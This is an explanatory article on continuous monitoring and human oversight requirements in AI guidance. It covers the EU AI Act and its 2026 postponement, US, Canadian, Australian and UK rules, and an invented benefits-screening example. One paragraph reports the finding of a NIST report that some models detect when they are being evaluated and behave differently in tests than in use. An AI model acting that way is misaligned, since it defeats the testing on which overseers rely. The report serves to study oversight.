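# Continuous monitoring and human oversight requirements in national AI safety guidance

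## What monitoring and human oversight mean in AI guidance

Continuous monitoring and human oversight are two duties that governments ask organisations to accept when they use artificial intelligence (AI). Monitoring means measuring a system repeatedly after it enters use to check whether it still works as intended. Human oversight means giving a person the means to understand the system's output, question it, override it or stop the system. The two usually appear together, as they do in the European Union's 2024 AI Act, US policy for federal agencies, and voluntary advice such as the Australian National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025). Many of the systems concerned do routine work, such as ranking job applicants, marking suspicious areas on brain scans or answering customers' questions.

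"Continuous" monitoring can include periodic checks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) counts any type of measurement as monitoring if it takes place once a system is at least partly in operation, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. By this definition, a weekly check of a few dozen decisions is monitoring.

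In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a working definition of oversight that came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. They define it as a deliberate activity in which one or more people watch how a system operates and what it produces, and intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight is deliberate, somebody has to be assigned to do it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which is a harder test than whether a person was present.

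Monitoring and human oversight both need a standard to measure a system against, and the European Commission's online *Article 3* of the AI Act defines one. A system's "intended purpose" is the use its supplier intends, including the specific context and conditions, as the supplier describes them in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Its "performance" is "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose". So if a company sells a tool for reading X-rays of adults' wrists, the tool performs well in the Act's sense only if it reads those X-rays well, regardless of how well it reads X-rays of ankles.

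Monitoring and human oversight each achieve little without the other. A chart showing six months of rising error rates protects nobody if no one is assigned to check it, or if the person who checks it cannot switch the system off. A person who can stop the system but has no measurements is hardly better placed, because they see one case at a time, and many faults, such as unequal treatment of two groups, show only across hundreds of cases. The AI Act ties the duties together for this reason. Under the Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to notice anomalies and to override or halt the system. *Recital 73*, a passage from the Act's explanatory preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes people who can stop a system "if it does not perform as intended". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the oversight duty applies from 2 December 2027 for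 the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The loop that the guidance assumes

Two organisations normally share the work. The provider develops the AI system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. Australia's Centre says "developer" for roughly the first role, and one organisation can fill both. The provider knows how it built the system but may have hundreds of customers, while the deployer knows what happened in a particular case. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) places the deployer's cycle of setting up, using and inspecting a system within a longer period, from first deployment to retirement, in which the provider remains responsible for design and updates. The law depends on information passing between the two. Under the Commission's *Article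 72*, the provider's duty, which the Act calls "post-market monitoring", is to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, and deployers may supply some of that data.

Together, the duties form a loop. The organisation states how the system should operate, records what it does, and compares the two. A person with authority decides whether a departure matters. Someone then corrects the system, or the way people use it, and the organisation reports the problem to those who need to know. Since a correction usually changes the system's purpose or behaviour, the organisation then needs to review its original statement.

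These steps recur across the guidance, though few documents set them out in exactly this order. The step-by-step edition of Australia's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) has a numbered practice for nearly every one: acceptance criteria that reflect the intended use, performance metrics, response plans, incident reports, two-way communication between developer and deployer, and criteria for retiring a system that no longer performs. The Commission's *Article 26* lists similar steps for deployers of high-risk AI systems, the Act's term for systems in listed sensitive uses or with a safety role in regulated products. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor operation, keep logs, suspend use when a risk appears, and inform the provider and the authorities.

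In an invented example, a city benefits office handles 200 housing support claims a day. It buys a screening tool from a software company, so the company is the provider and the office is the deployer. The tool flags some claims, and a caseworker must check each of those before anyone decides it. Unflagged claims go on to payment.

Before the first claim arrives, the office uses the company's instructions to write down that it expects the tool to flag claims with missing or contradictory documents and let sound ones through. Once the tool is running, the office logs every claim and every flag, and caseworkers add what they found when they checked. Each week an analyst compares the log with the written expectations. She also has a few unflagged claims checked by hand, since nobody would otherwise find mistakes among those.

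In spring the office opens the scheme to self-employed people, whose income varies from month to month. The software hasn't changed, but within weeks the tool is flagging most of the new claims as contradictory, and people with valid papers are waiting for their rent money. The analyst takes the figures to the team leader, who has the authority to act on them. He switches the tool off for self-employed claimants and assigns caseworkers to handle those claims and clear the backlog. The office tells the company, which discovers that it trained the tool only on employees' payslips, warns its other customers and starts work on a new version. The office also rewrites its statement of what the tool is for. If the delays had done serious enough harm, the law might also have required a report to a regulator.

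In a hospital, the same cycle can run on several timescales at once. Gaube and colleagues describe it as a control loop in which people monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, using the example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding on brain scans. A radiologist who spots a wrong result corrects that patient's report immediately, but would struggle to see a wider pattern. A clinical safety officer looks for patterns in false alarms and missed cases over a longer period, by which time it is too late to help the patients already affected. If the pattern is bad, the clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected kinds of case and reports to the vendor.

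### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers already test AI systems before release. Rao and colleagues consider those tests valuable but argue that they cannot establish how a system will behave after release. Testers mostly work in controlled settings, which do not capture the enormous variety of ways people use a system. Many AI systems can also respond to the same input with subtly or even vastly different behaviour from one run to the next, so a system that passed a test once may not pass it again. Organisations also put systems into new settings, or the settings change around them, as happened when the benefits office admitted the self-employed.

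That last kind of problem is often called drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, that can degrade performance. Drift can occur without any change to the software, but some systems also change after release. Australia's National Artificial Intelligence Centre describes a system that worked well last month but answers differently today because someone has trained it on additional data. The Commission's *Recital 155* singles out systems that keep learning in use as a reason for post-market monitoring.

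Rao and colleagues also note that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, and so may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. If they do, better pre-release tests would still not show how the models behave after release, because the test itself changes their behaviour.

The NIST report surveys practice and opinion, drawing on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts, as well as staff from more than ten federal agencies. It does not measure how many failures monitoring catches. Rao and colleagues describe best practices, validated methods and even the vocabulary as still at an early stage, so the methods for monitoring systems after release are less developed than the case for doing it.

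### In the loop, on the loop, and in control

A human is "in the loop" when a person must act before each output takes effect. A human is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in. Baum and Laux compare the first person to a gate and the second to a switch. In the benefits tool, a flagged claim waits for a caseworker (in the loop), while an unflagged claim goes to payment unless somebody intervenes (on the loop). Baum and Laux also discuss an older scale of automation, which places a computer that acts only if a human approves one level below a computer that acts unless a human vetoes it within a limited time. The difference matters if the human falls asleep, because only the second computer will still act.

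People on the loop can also work at a distance from individual decisions. They may watch the system in real time, read its logs every week and adjust how it treats future cases, or set limits in advance on what it may do. The benefits analyst takes the second approach, so her weekly review comes too late to affect the previous week's claims.

Putting a person in the loop does not guarantee oversight, since someone who clicks "approve" on every case without thinking blocks nothing. Baum and Laux go further and reserve the term "human oversight" for people on the loop, who are prepared for the task and in a position to carry it out. Official usage is broader. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre, for instance, lists mandatory human review of high-stakes decisions, which puts a person in the loop, as one form that meaningful oversight can take.

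In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish oversight from control differently. They worry that regulators use the two words interchangeably and so risk making laws vague. They define control as operational work, done before or during a system's operation, that aims to prevent failures, either through programmed limits or by requiring a person to approve each action. Oversight happens after the fact, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair them or give people a reason to avoid future ones. They call the two together "supervision". Oversight can prevent a failure only if it includes some control. For example, an alarm that summons a human is of little use if that person cannot stop the machine. By these definitions, the stop button in Article 14 is an instrument of control, even though the article is titled "Human oversight".

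Manheim and Homewood acknowledge that the boundary is not sharp, using the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end who rejects faulty goods. One can describe the inspector as overseeing the line, or treat the line and inspector as a single system with a human in the loop. Managers have to choose a description and should write down what the inspector is there to prevent.

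The distinction matters because control and oversight fail under different conditions. A person can control a system only if they have time to intervene and understand what it is doing. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for anyone to supervise each stroke. Manheim and Homewood argue that watching an AI model rewrite parts of a complex program in real time achieves little, because even the program's own developers often cannot tell what a change will do. Oversight after the fact works only when someone can undo the harm. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent transfer, but a benefits office that pays arrears cannot give back a flat to a tenant whose landlord has already evicted them. Manheim and Homewood conclude that no form of supervision may be adequate for some systems, and that an organisation should have to argue that its arrangements suffice for the risk. Most government guidance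 is based on the more optimistic assumption that adequate arrangements exist, and it still uses "human oversight" to mean both real-time control and oversight after the fact.

### Where the two duties come from

The pairing of monitoring and human oversight is older than modern AI. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people supervise partly autonomous underwater vehicles. Bainbridge (1983), in a paper on the "ironies of automation", observed that an automated system leaves its operator two tasks, checking that it is working correctly and, if it is not, taking over or calling someone more experienced. These are nearly the same as the two duties in today's guidance, but Bainbridge described them as part of a problem. Designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave that person whatever they could not work out how to automate,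 often with little thought for the support the job needs.

Monitoring by the supplier derives more from product safety. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960, governments set up schemes for doctors to report suspected side effects of medicines already on sale, because a trial on a few thousand patients can easily miss a rare harm. Makers of medical devices came under similar duties. The AI Act takes the terms "post-market monitoring", "serious incidents" and "recalls" from this field. Article 72 lets providers whose products already fall under certain EU safety laws include the AI requirements in the monitoring systems they run for those laws.

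Data-protection law contributed limits on automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions about people "based solely on automated processing", and the EU's Court of Justice has held that merely producing a credit score can count as such a decision. Baum and Laux point out that, read literally, this wording exempts any decision in which a human took part, even if that person only rubber-stamped it. The AI ethics principles of about 2019 treated human involvement more as a safeguard against harm. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, traces the idea to the 2019 AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD, which has since updated the principles, presents oversight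 as a way to deal with misuse and with uses outside a system's intended purpose. The AI Act later devoted an article to human oversight and added a requirement that people be able to oversee high-risk systems "effectively".

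## Which countries require them, and with what legal force

Most governments that publish advice on AI recommend monitoring and human oversight, but far fewer require them. The documents fall into four groups with different legal force. Statutes bind the companies and public bodies they cover, and a regulator or court can enforce them. Rules for government agencies bind officials, and the executive can usually change them without parliamentary approval. Voluntary guidance binds nobody by itself. Technical standards, written by committees of experts, many of them from industry, are also voluntary, though a law can give organisations legal benefits for following them.

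The hypothetical housing office's duties would depend on where it was. In an EU city, a statute will cover its screening tool. The main national AI rules in Canada and the United States bind only federal bodies, so they would not apply to a city office there. An Australian council would have detailed but voluntary guidance. Privacy law and the ordinary rules of fair administration would still apply in all these places.

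### Statutes

The EU's AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without national legislation. The law firm Cooley notes that it also covers companies outside the EU if they sell AI in the EU or if people there use their systems' output. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts systems into four levels of risk and lists exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and AI for robot-assisted surgery as high-risk. High-risk systems are subject to the duties already described: design for oversight (Article 14), post-market monitoring (Article 72) and the deployer's obligations (Article 26).

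For the listed uses, these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) entered into force and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. (Systems for public authorities that are already on the market by then have until 2 August 2030.)

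The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 72 is in a later chapter, so the provider's duty to monitor formally began in August 2026. But it has had little or nothing to apply to, because Article 6, the rule that makes a system high-risk, is in Section 1 and is postponed. The natural reading is that post-market monitoring is postponed too. The Commission's deadline fits this reading, since it has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, three months before the listed uses come under the Act. That guidance will contain a voluntary template. The original Act required the Commission to issue a compulsory one, but the legislators decided that providers needed room to fit monitoring to their own organisations.

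The amendment also moves machinery out of the Act's main regime and requires the Commission to write matching requirements, including post-market monitoring, into the EU's machinery rules by August 2028. For other regulated products, it lets the Commission limit some of the Act's duties where the product's own safety law protects people at least as well. The Commission can limit Article 14's requirement to design systems for human oversight, but not the monitoring duties in Articles 26 and 72. Even if medical-device law governs how an AI scanner is designed for oversight, the hospital that uses it will still have to monitor it, and the manufacturer will still have to collect performance data.

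South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026, which puts the country ahead of the EU for now. The Act covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in fields such as health care, hiring, lending and public services. Businesses that develop such systems, or offer products and services built on them, must run a risk management plan, provide for human management and supervision, and keep records of what they did. A business that only uses a bought tool in its own work generally counts as a "user" and has none of these duties, so many organisations that the EU calls deployers are exempt. Only developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power have an explicit duty to monitor safety incidents. For ordinary high-impact systems, any duty to monitor would have to come from the risk management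 plan. The government has promised a grace period before it imposes fines.

China regulates particular kinds of online service. Its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what a user sees next, require providers to review and verify their models, data and results regularly and to set up ways for staff to intervene manually. Japan mainly asks businesses to cooperate with government policy under its 2025 AI law, which contains no fines. Japan's advice on monitoring and human judgment is in separate, voluntary guidelines. India's government also chose guidelines, in November 2025, because it believed existing laws could deal with most of the risks.

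### Was the EU right to postpone?

In the recitals to the 2026 regulation, the European Union justifies the delay on the grounds that the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their national authorities. It argues that starting on time would have raised compliance costs by more than the benefit of keeping the original date. According to Cooley, companies and member states had complained that firms could not know how to demonstrate conformity.

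The standards matter because the Act's requirements are broad. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a harmonised standard translates a legal requirement into technical specifications. Once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply. Without a standard, the maker of a credit-scoring model has to work out alone what "effective" human oversight means for its product and then defend the answer to a regulator.

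The standards were late. CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards organisations, set up a joint committee for AI in June 2021. They sent their draft of *AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) to members for comment in May 2026, less than three months before the original deadline. The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was no further along. Serbia's national standards body, ISS (2026), opened its project to adopt the text only in March 2026, and its entry shows no citation in the Official Journal.

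The committee had already tried to speed up its work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure under which the organisations publish a draft without a final vote if members approve it at the comment stage, leaving any comments for the next version. They also gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group of writers. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Keeping the August 2026 date would have meant starting without standards, and even a shorter delay would have put more pressure on a process that some members already thought was too rushed.

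Opponents answer that the delay harms people. In November 2025, more than a hundred civil society organisations signed an open letter calling the wider package of digital reforms, from which this amendment came, a rollback of fundamental rights. The EU's data protection authorities also expressed concern about the postponement in their joint opinion of January 2026. For another sixteen months, a job applicant wrongly rejected by a CV-sorting tool will have no assurance under the AI Act that anyone is monitoring the tool or can overrule it.

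A less obvious cost comes from the way the Act treats existing products. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the start date, it can go on selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A CV-sorting tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the duties for years. Moving the start date adds to the number of such tools. It also gives their makers a reason to avoid redesigning them, which is an odd incentive for a safety law to create. (Public authorities cannot rely on this exemption beyond 2030.)

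Following a standard is also optional under the Act, and a provider can show in some other way that it meets the requirements. This reply is only partly convincing for providers, who must make design decisions that are expensive to reverse. A small company that guesses wrong may have to rebuild its product.

The case against postponing the EU AI Act's duties is much stronger for deployers than for providers. A hospital does not need a European standard to name a person who watches a tool, give that person the authority to suspend it, and keep the logs. The draft standard on human oversight would not help the hospital much, since StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry describes it as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. One difficulty is that Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, and providers do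 not yet have to write those instructions in the form set out in the Act. But the legislators could have started the simplest deployer duties on time, with an exception where the instructions were missing. They postponed all the duties together, and the lateness of the standards does not explain that choice very well.

The new dates are fixed, so the duties will start whether or not the standards are finished. The Commission originally proposed starting the duties some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates, but Parliament and the member states preferred certainty. The recitals say only that the Commission "should ensure" that support is in place in due time.

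### Rules that bind government agencies

The main American text is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies. The memorandum binds all executive departments and agencies, including independent regulators such as those for financial markets. It does not cover AI in national security systems, and the intelligence agencies need not follow its risk management practices.

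A 2020 law required OMB to issue guidance of this kind but left much of the content to the executive, which can change it quickly. The Biden administration issued the first version on 28 March 2024, and the Trump administration replaced it on 3 April 2025. Friedler (2026) traces the protections in the two memoranda to work by civil rights groups, academics and officials on discrimination by AI systems. Both versions require monitoring and human oversight, although the tone changed markedly and the new version opens with an instruction to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements".

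The duties apply to high-impact AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must carry out testing and periodic human review of these systems "where feasible". The monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system, and changes in its data or the context of its use. OMB is much vaguer about human oversight. Agencies must ensure that oversight, intervention and accountability are "suitable for high-impact use cases" and, when practicable, that the system has a fail-safe. That wording sets no minimum for the number of reviewers, their training or the time they have for each review.

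Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put these practices in place. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI, although senior officials can grant waivers. Small, short pilot projects are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. M-25-21 also states that it creates no rights for the public, so people cannot sue on the basis of the memorandum alone if an unmonitored system rejects their claim.

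Canada's equivalent, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, is older and more exact. It dates from 2019 and covers systems that make administrative decisions about clients, or assessments related to such decisions. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, about 97 federal institutions must follow it; exceptions include the Canada Revenue Agency. Institutions must apply it to any system they developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and to older systems they significantly modify. The directive applies regardless of the technology used, so even a simple set of rules is in scope if it replaces or assists an official's judgment.

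Canada's scope is wider than that of M-25-21. Under the American definition, an agency can decide that its AI is not high-impact because the output is only one minor input among several. In Canada, a system is covered even if it only writes a summary that an official reads before deciding. The American approach spares agencies a lot of paperwork on marginal tools, but they must judge how much their own staff rely on a machine, and people do not always judge this well.

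Canada requires more human involvement in automated decisions that have greater impact. Before launching a system, a department fills in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The score places the system on one of four levels, from Level I for decisions with little, easily reversible impact to Level IV for those with very high, irreversible impact. Under the directive's 2023 wording, a system at Level I or II may make decisions without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points in the process and make the final decision.

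The Government of Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 24 June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the division between lower and upper levels but added requirements at each. At Levels I and II, people would take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system. At Levels III and IV, they would review its decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness. Departments would also have to record each override and use those records to find and correct problems.

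If a Canadian federal department ran the invented housing tool, whether the tool was lawful in its present form would depend on its level. At Level II, unflagged claims could go straight to payment. Level III requires a human to make the final decision, so staff would have to review all 200 claims a day instead of only the flagged ones. Which of the two levels applies depends partly on whether the harm is reversible, and an eviction after a missed payment is hard to reverse.

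The two countries would also treat the arrival of self-employed claimants differently. In the United States, M-25-21 would require monitoring that could detect the change in the tool's circumstances. The Government of Canada requires a department to verify compliance again, with an updated impact assessment, when its client population changes. The department would have to do this when it changed the scheme, even if the error rate had not risen.

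Mabkhout argues in the Canadian law journal *Lex Electronica* that directives guide official discretion but lack a true binding legal status, using this one as the example. The directive is compulsory inside government because the Treasury Board can impose consequences on departments and officials under financial administration law, but citizens cannot rely on it in the same way as an Act of Parliament.

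Australia's federal departments must follow the *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, whose second version took effect in December 2025. The Digital Transformation Agency, which advises federal bodies on technology, issued a more detailed AI technical standard in July 2025. The standard covers a system from design to retirement and labels its criteria, including those for monitoring, as either required or recommended. Neither document applies to state governments, councils or companies.

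### Voluntary guidance

The texts are advisory for everyone else in Australia. The fourth of the ten "guardrails" in the Voluntary AI Safety Standard of September 2024 covered testing and monitoring, and the fifth covered human control. In October 2025 the National Artificial Intelligence Centre replaced the standard with *Guidance for AI adoption*, which condenses the ten guardrails into six practices and keeps both duties. The government had also proposed compulsory guardrails for high-risk settings in 2024, but it dropped that approach in its National AI Plan of December 2025 and relied on existing law instead.

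The best-known voluntary text is probably the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. It groups its guidance under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage). In it, NIST recommends that organisations monitor a system's behaviour in production and define, assess and document their processes for human oversight. NIST does not regulate companies' use of AI and cannot penalise those that ignore the framework.

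The United Kingdom relies on existing regulators rather than a general AI statute. In a 2023 white paper, the government set out five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, and asked regulators, such as those for data protection, finance and medicines, to apply them within their own powers. The *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) tells civil servants to keep "meaningful human control at the right stages". People also have a legal right, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, to obtain human intervention in significant decisions that a machine made without meaningful human involvement. Singapore also relies mainly on voluntary frameworks, including one from January 2026 on AI agents.

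The table sets the main texts side by side.

| Text and issuer | Who must follow it | Monitoring | Human oversight | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act (European Union) | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Providers analyse performance data throughout a system's life; deployers monitor operation | Providers design for it; deployers appoint competent people | Law in force; high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 (listed uses) and 2 August 2028 (products) |
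| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | Businesses that develop high-impact AI or offer services built on it | Run a risk management plan | Human management and supervision | In force since January 2026 |
| M-25-21 (OMB) | US federal agencies using high-impact AI | Testing and periodic human review "where feasible" | "Suitable for high-impact use cases" | Deadline for agencies passed in April 2026 |
| Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat) | About 97 federal institutions | Monitor outcomes on a schedule | A human makes the final decision at Levels III and IV | In force; amended in June 2025 |
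| AI technical standard (Australian Digital Transformation Agency) | Written for federal agencies | Criteria for systems in operation | Criteria across the life cycle | Published in July 2025 |
| *Guidance for AI adoption* (Australian National AI Centre) | Nobody | Test and monitor | Maintain human control | Replaced the 2024 standard in October 2025 |
| AI Risk Management Framework (NIST) | Nobody | Monitor behaviour in production | Define, assess and document the process | Voluntary; published in January 2023 |
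| *AI Playbook* (UK government) | Guidance for civil servants | Manage the full life cycle | Meaningful control at the right stages | Published in February 2025 |
| prEN 18229-3 (CEN and CENELEC) | Nobody; written mainly for providers | Outside its main subject | Terms, requirements and guidance | In draft during 2026 |

### How voluntary text becomes binding

A company that no AI law covers may still have to monitor its product because a large customer, such as a government, insists on it. Canada's directive does not bind software companies, but a vendor may lose a government sale by refusing the terms the directive sets for departments. Under the 2023 text, departments that license proprietary software must keep the right to access and test it, and to let outside auditors do the same, when needed for an investigation or court case.

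The law firm Wiley's summary, *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, lists ongoing monitoring and human oversight among seven practices that U.S. federal agencies must carry out for high-impact AI. An agency that rents a model over the internet cannot inspect it directly. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) allows such an agency to test the system before deployment by sending it queries, or by giving the vendor evaluation data and getting the results back. The agency needs the vendor's help to use the second method and to find out whether the model has changed after launch, so it has to require that help in the contract. OMB issued a companion memorandum on procurement, M-25-22, to align contracts with these requirements.

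Private contracts can also make voluntary practices binding. If the invented housing office were in Australia, where *Guidance for AI adoption* is optional, it could copy the guidance's practices into its agreement with the tool's provider, requiring monthly error figures, notice of every software update and a switch that turns the tool off for one group of claimants. A provider that then stopped sending the figures would be in breach of contract, even though the guidance is voluntary. Customers who do not want to write such terms themselves can ask for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

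A sector regulator can put pressure on firms to follow general advice. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, asks larger banks to keep checking that their models, including AI models, perform as intended. This is part of its principles on "model risk", which took effect in 2024. Canada's banking supervisor has a comparable guideline that takes effect in May 2027. Neither document is a statute, but the supervisor that wrote it also examines banks and can demand changes. Firms in sectors without such a supervisor do not face equivalent pressure.

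Legislators can also attach a legal benefit to following a voluntary text. The EU presumes compliance when harmonised standards are followed. A Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation and substantially follows NIST's framework or a comparable one. Even without such a provision, a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care may consider what the published guidance recommended.

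These routes work only if someone has the power and the will to use them. A small council buying a standard product may have to accept vendor terms that give it no right to error figures. A contract also generally protects only the parties to it. If the housing tool's provider breaks its promise to report errors, the office can sue, but the tenant whose rent money arrives late usually cannot, and has to appeal the decision or complain under privacy law instead.

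## Defining and recording how a system is meant to operate

Carrying out a statutory or contractual duty to monitor requires a written description of how the system should work. Suppose the analyst in the invented housing office finds that the screening tool wrongly flagged twelve claims in one day. She cannot tell whether that is a fault or an ordinary day until somebody has stated how many wrong flags to expect. Unwritten expectations also tend to shift. After a few months of twelve wrong flags a day, the staff will probably regard twelve as normal.

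### What the EU requires in writing

Under the AI Act, the provider writes most of the description of how a system is meant to operate. The current text divides this description between instructions for use, which go to the deployer, and technical documentation, which the provider keeps for the authorities. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out that text in full.

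Under Article 13, the instructions must state the intended purpose, the accuracy that the provider measured and users can expect, and any known circumstances that may lower it. Where appropriate, they also give the system's performance for particular groups of people and the kind of input data it needs. They describe the human oversight measures, the maintenance and any system changes the provider has already planned. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the accuracy figure and the metric used to measure it.

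Article 9 of the Act requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider fixed beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. The Act sets no numbers itself, so a provider could declare an error rate of 4 percent or 14 percent, but would have to defend either as appropriate. Fixing the metrics and thresholds beforehand matters because a company that sees the results first can pick the measure that makes its product look best.

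The provider must also assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the intended purpose that one can expect from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a caseworker might treat a flag as evidence of fraud. The provider must describe in its instructions the risks of such misuse that it knows of or can foresee.

Annex IV of the Act lists the contents of the technical documentation, including the system's version, main design choices, training data and expected output, an explanation of why the chosen metrics suit the system, signed and dated test reports, and the post-market monitoring plan. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and hold it for ten years after the system goes on the market.

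Before selling a high-risk system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, credit and public benefits, the provider does this alone. So the housing tool's maker would write the description, test the tool against it and decide whether it passed. A regulator might read the file later, but no one outside the company has to review it before the tool is sold.

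### A specification for the housing tool

After the trouble with self-employed claimants, the software company in the invented example might write this:

> Version 2.1 helps caseworkers in municipal benefits offices find housing support claims with missing or contradictory documents. It covers adult employees who submit payslips, a tenancy agreement and bank statements. It does not cover self-employed claimants, detect fraud or decide who is entitled to support. The tool either flags a claim and names the documents responsible, or gives no flag. In tests on 5,000 past claims, it wrongly flagged 3 percent of all claims and failed to flag another 1 percent that had faulty documents, for a total error rate of 4 percent. No age group had an error rate above 6 percent. A caseworker must check every flag before the office decides the claim, and the office must check 20 randomly chosen unflagged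 claims a week. The team leader can switch the tool off for any group of claimants. Every three months the company retrains the model on claims of the same kind, and it releases the new version only if the error rate in the same test is 4 percent or lower.

At 200 claims a day, the office should expect about eight errors, of which six are needless flags and two are faulty claims that go on to payment. This split is more informative than the total. If only 3 percent of claims have faulty papers, a tool that never flagged anything would have an error rate of 3 percent, lower than this tool's rate of about 4 percent.

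An average can also hide a group. Suppose ten of the 200 daily claims come from self-employed people, and the tool gets six of those wrong and only two of the other 190. The overall error rate is still exactly 4 percent, although the tool fails most self-employed claimants. The specification avoids this by excluding them and by giving a limit for each age group. (How many extra errors the analyst should see before she suspects more than bad luck is a statistical question for the next section.)

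### Where the description fails

If a company wrote only that its tool "supports efficient benefits administration", no measurement could show that the tool had departed from that purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, call for a description "leaving no ambiguity regarding its scope and its intended use". If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough to exclude a use that the marketing promotes.

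Providers have a reason to state a system's purpose specifically, since a vague purpose can bring a product under the strictest duties. But the stated purpose determines only whether those duties apply. A general office assistant whose purpose legally includes sorting CVs still has no measured error rate on that task until somebody tests it.

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, asks what the intended purpose of a chatbot such as ChatGPT could be, since people use it to answer questions, automate work and cheer themselves up. Ferrario advises documenting the technical function (generating text from prompts) separately from the roles the system can take on, such as a "virtual therapist", and listing the uses the provider rules out. That would help, although no list will cover every use people think of.

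Even a precisely defined purpose may become outdated, because deployers change how they use a system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), written for the think tank CERRE with support from members including Apple and Microsoft, describes a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video. Schnurr thinks these changes probably make it a new system in law. Under Article 25, the retailer would then take on all of a provider's duties, and the original provider would have to give it technical documentation, details of known failure modes and access for testing.

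The answer is less clear if only one thing changes. In one of Schnurr's variants, the retailer extends the tool from shop jobs to every job it advertises. The housing office did much the same when it admitted self-employed claimants. The Act refers to a change "to an AI system", and the office changed only who could apply, so it probably did not become a provider. It did breach Article 26 by using the tool outside the instructions. A new population also arguably gives the tool a new purpose, because the legal definition of purpose includes the context and conditions of use. Schnurr asks for official guidance on how much expansion is too much.

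Deployers have a reason to make their changes look small. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a company that steers a language model with prompts instead of training it further, so it can argue that it did not substantially modify the system, even though the effect on the output may be the same. This argument should fail because the legal definition depends on how a change affects compliance or purpose and does not mention technique, but someone has to examine the change closely enough to notice that effect.

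### Is an updated system still the same system?

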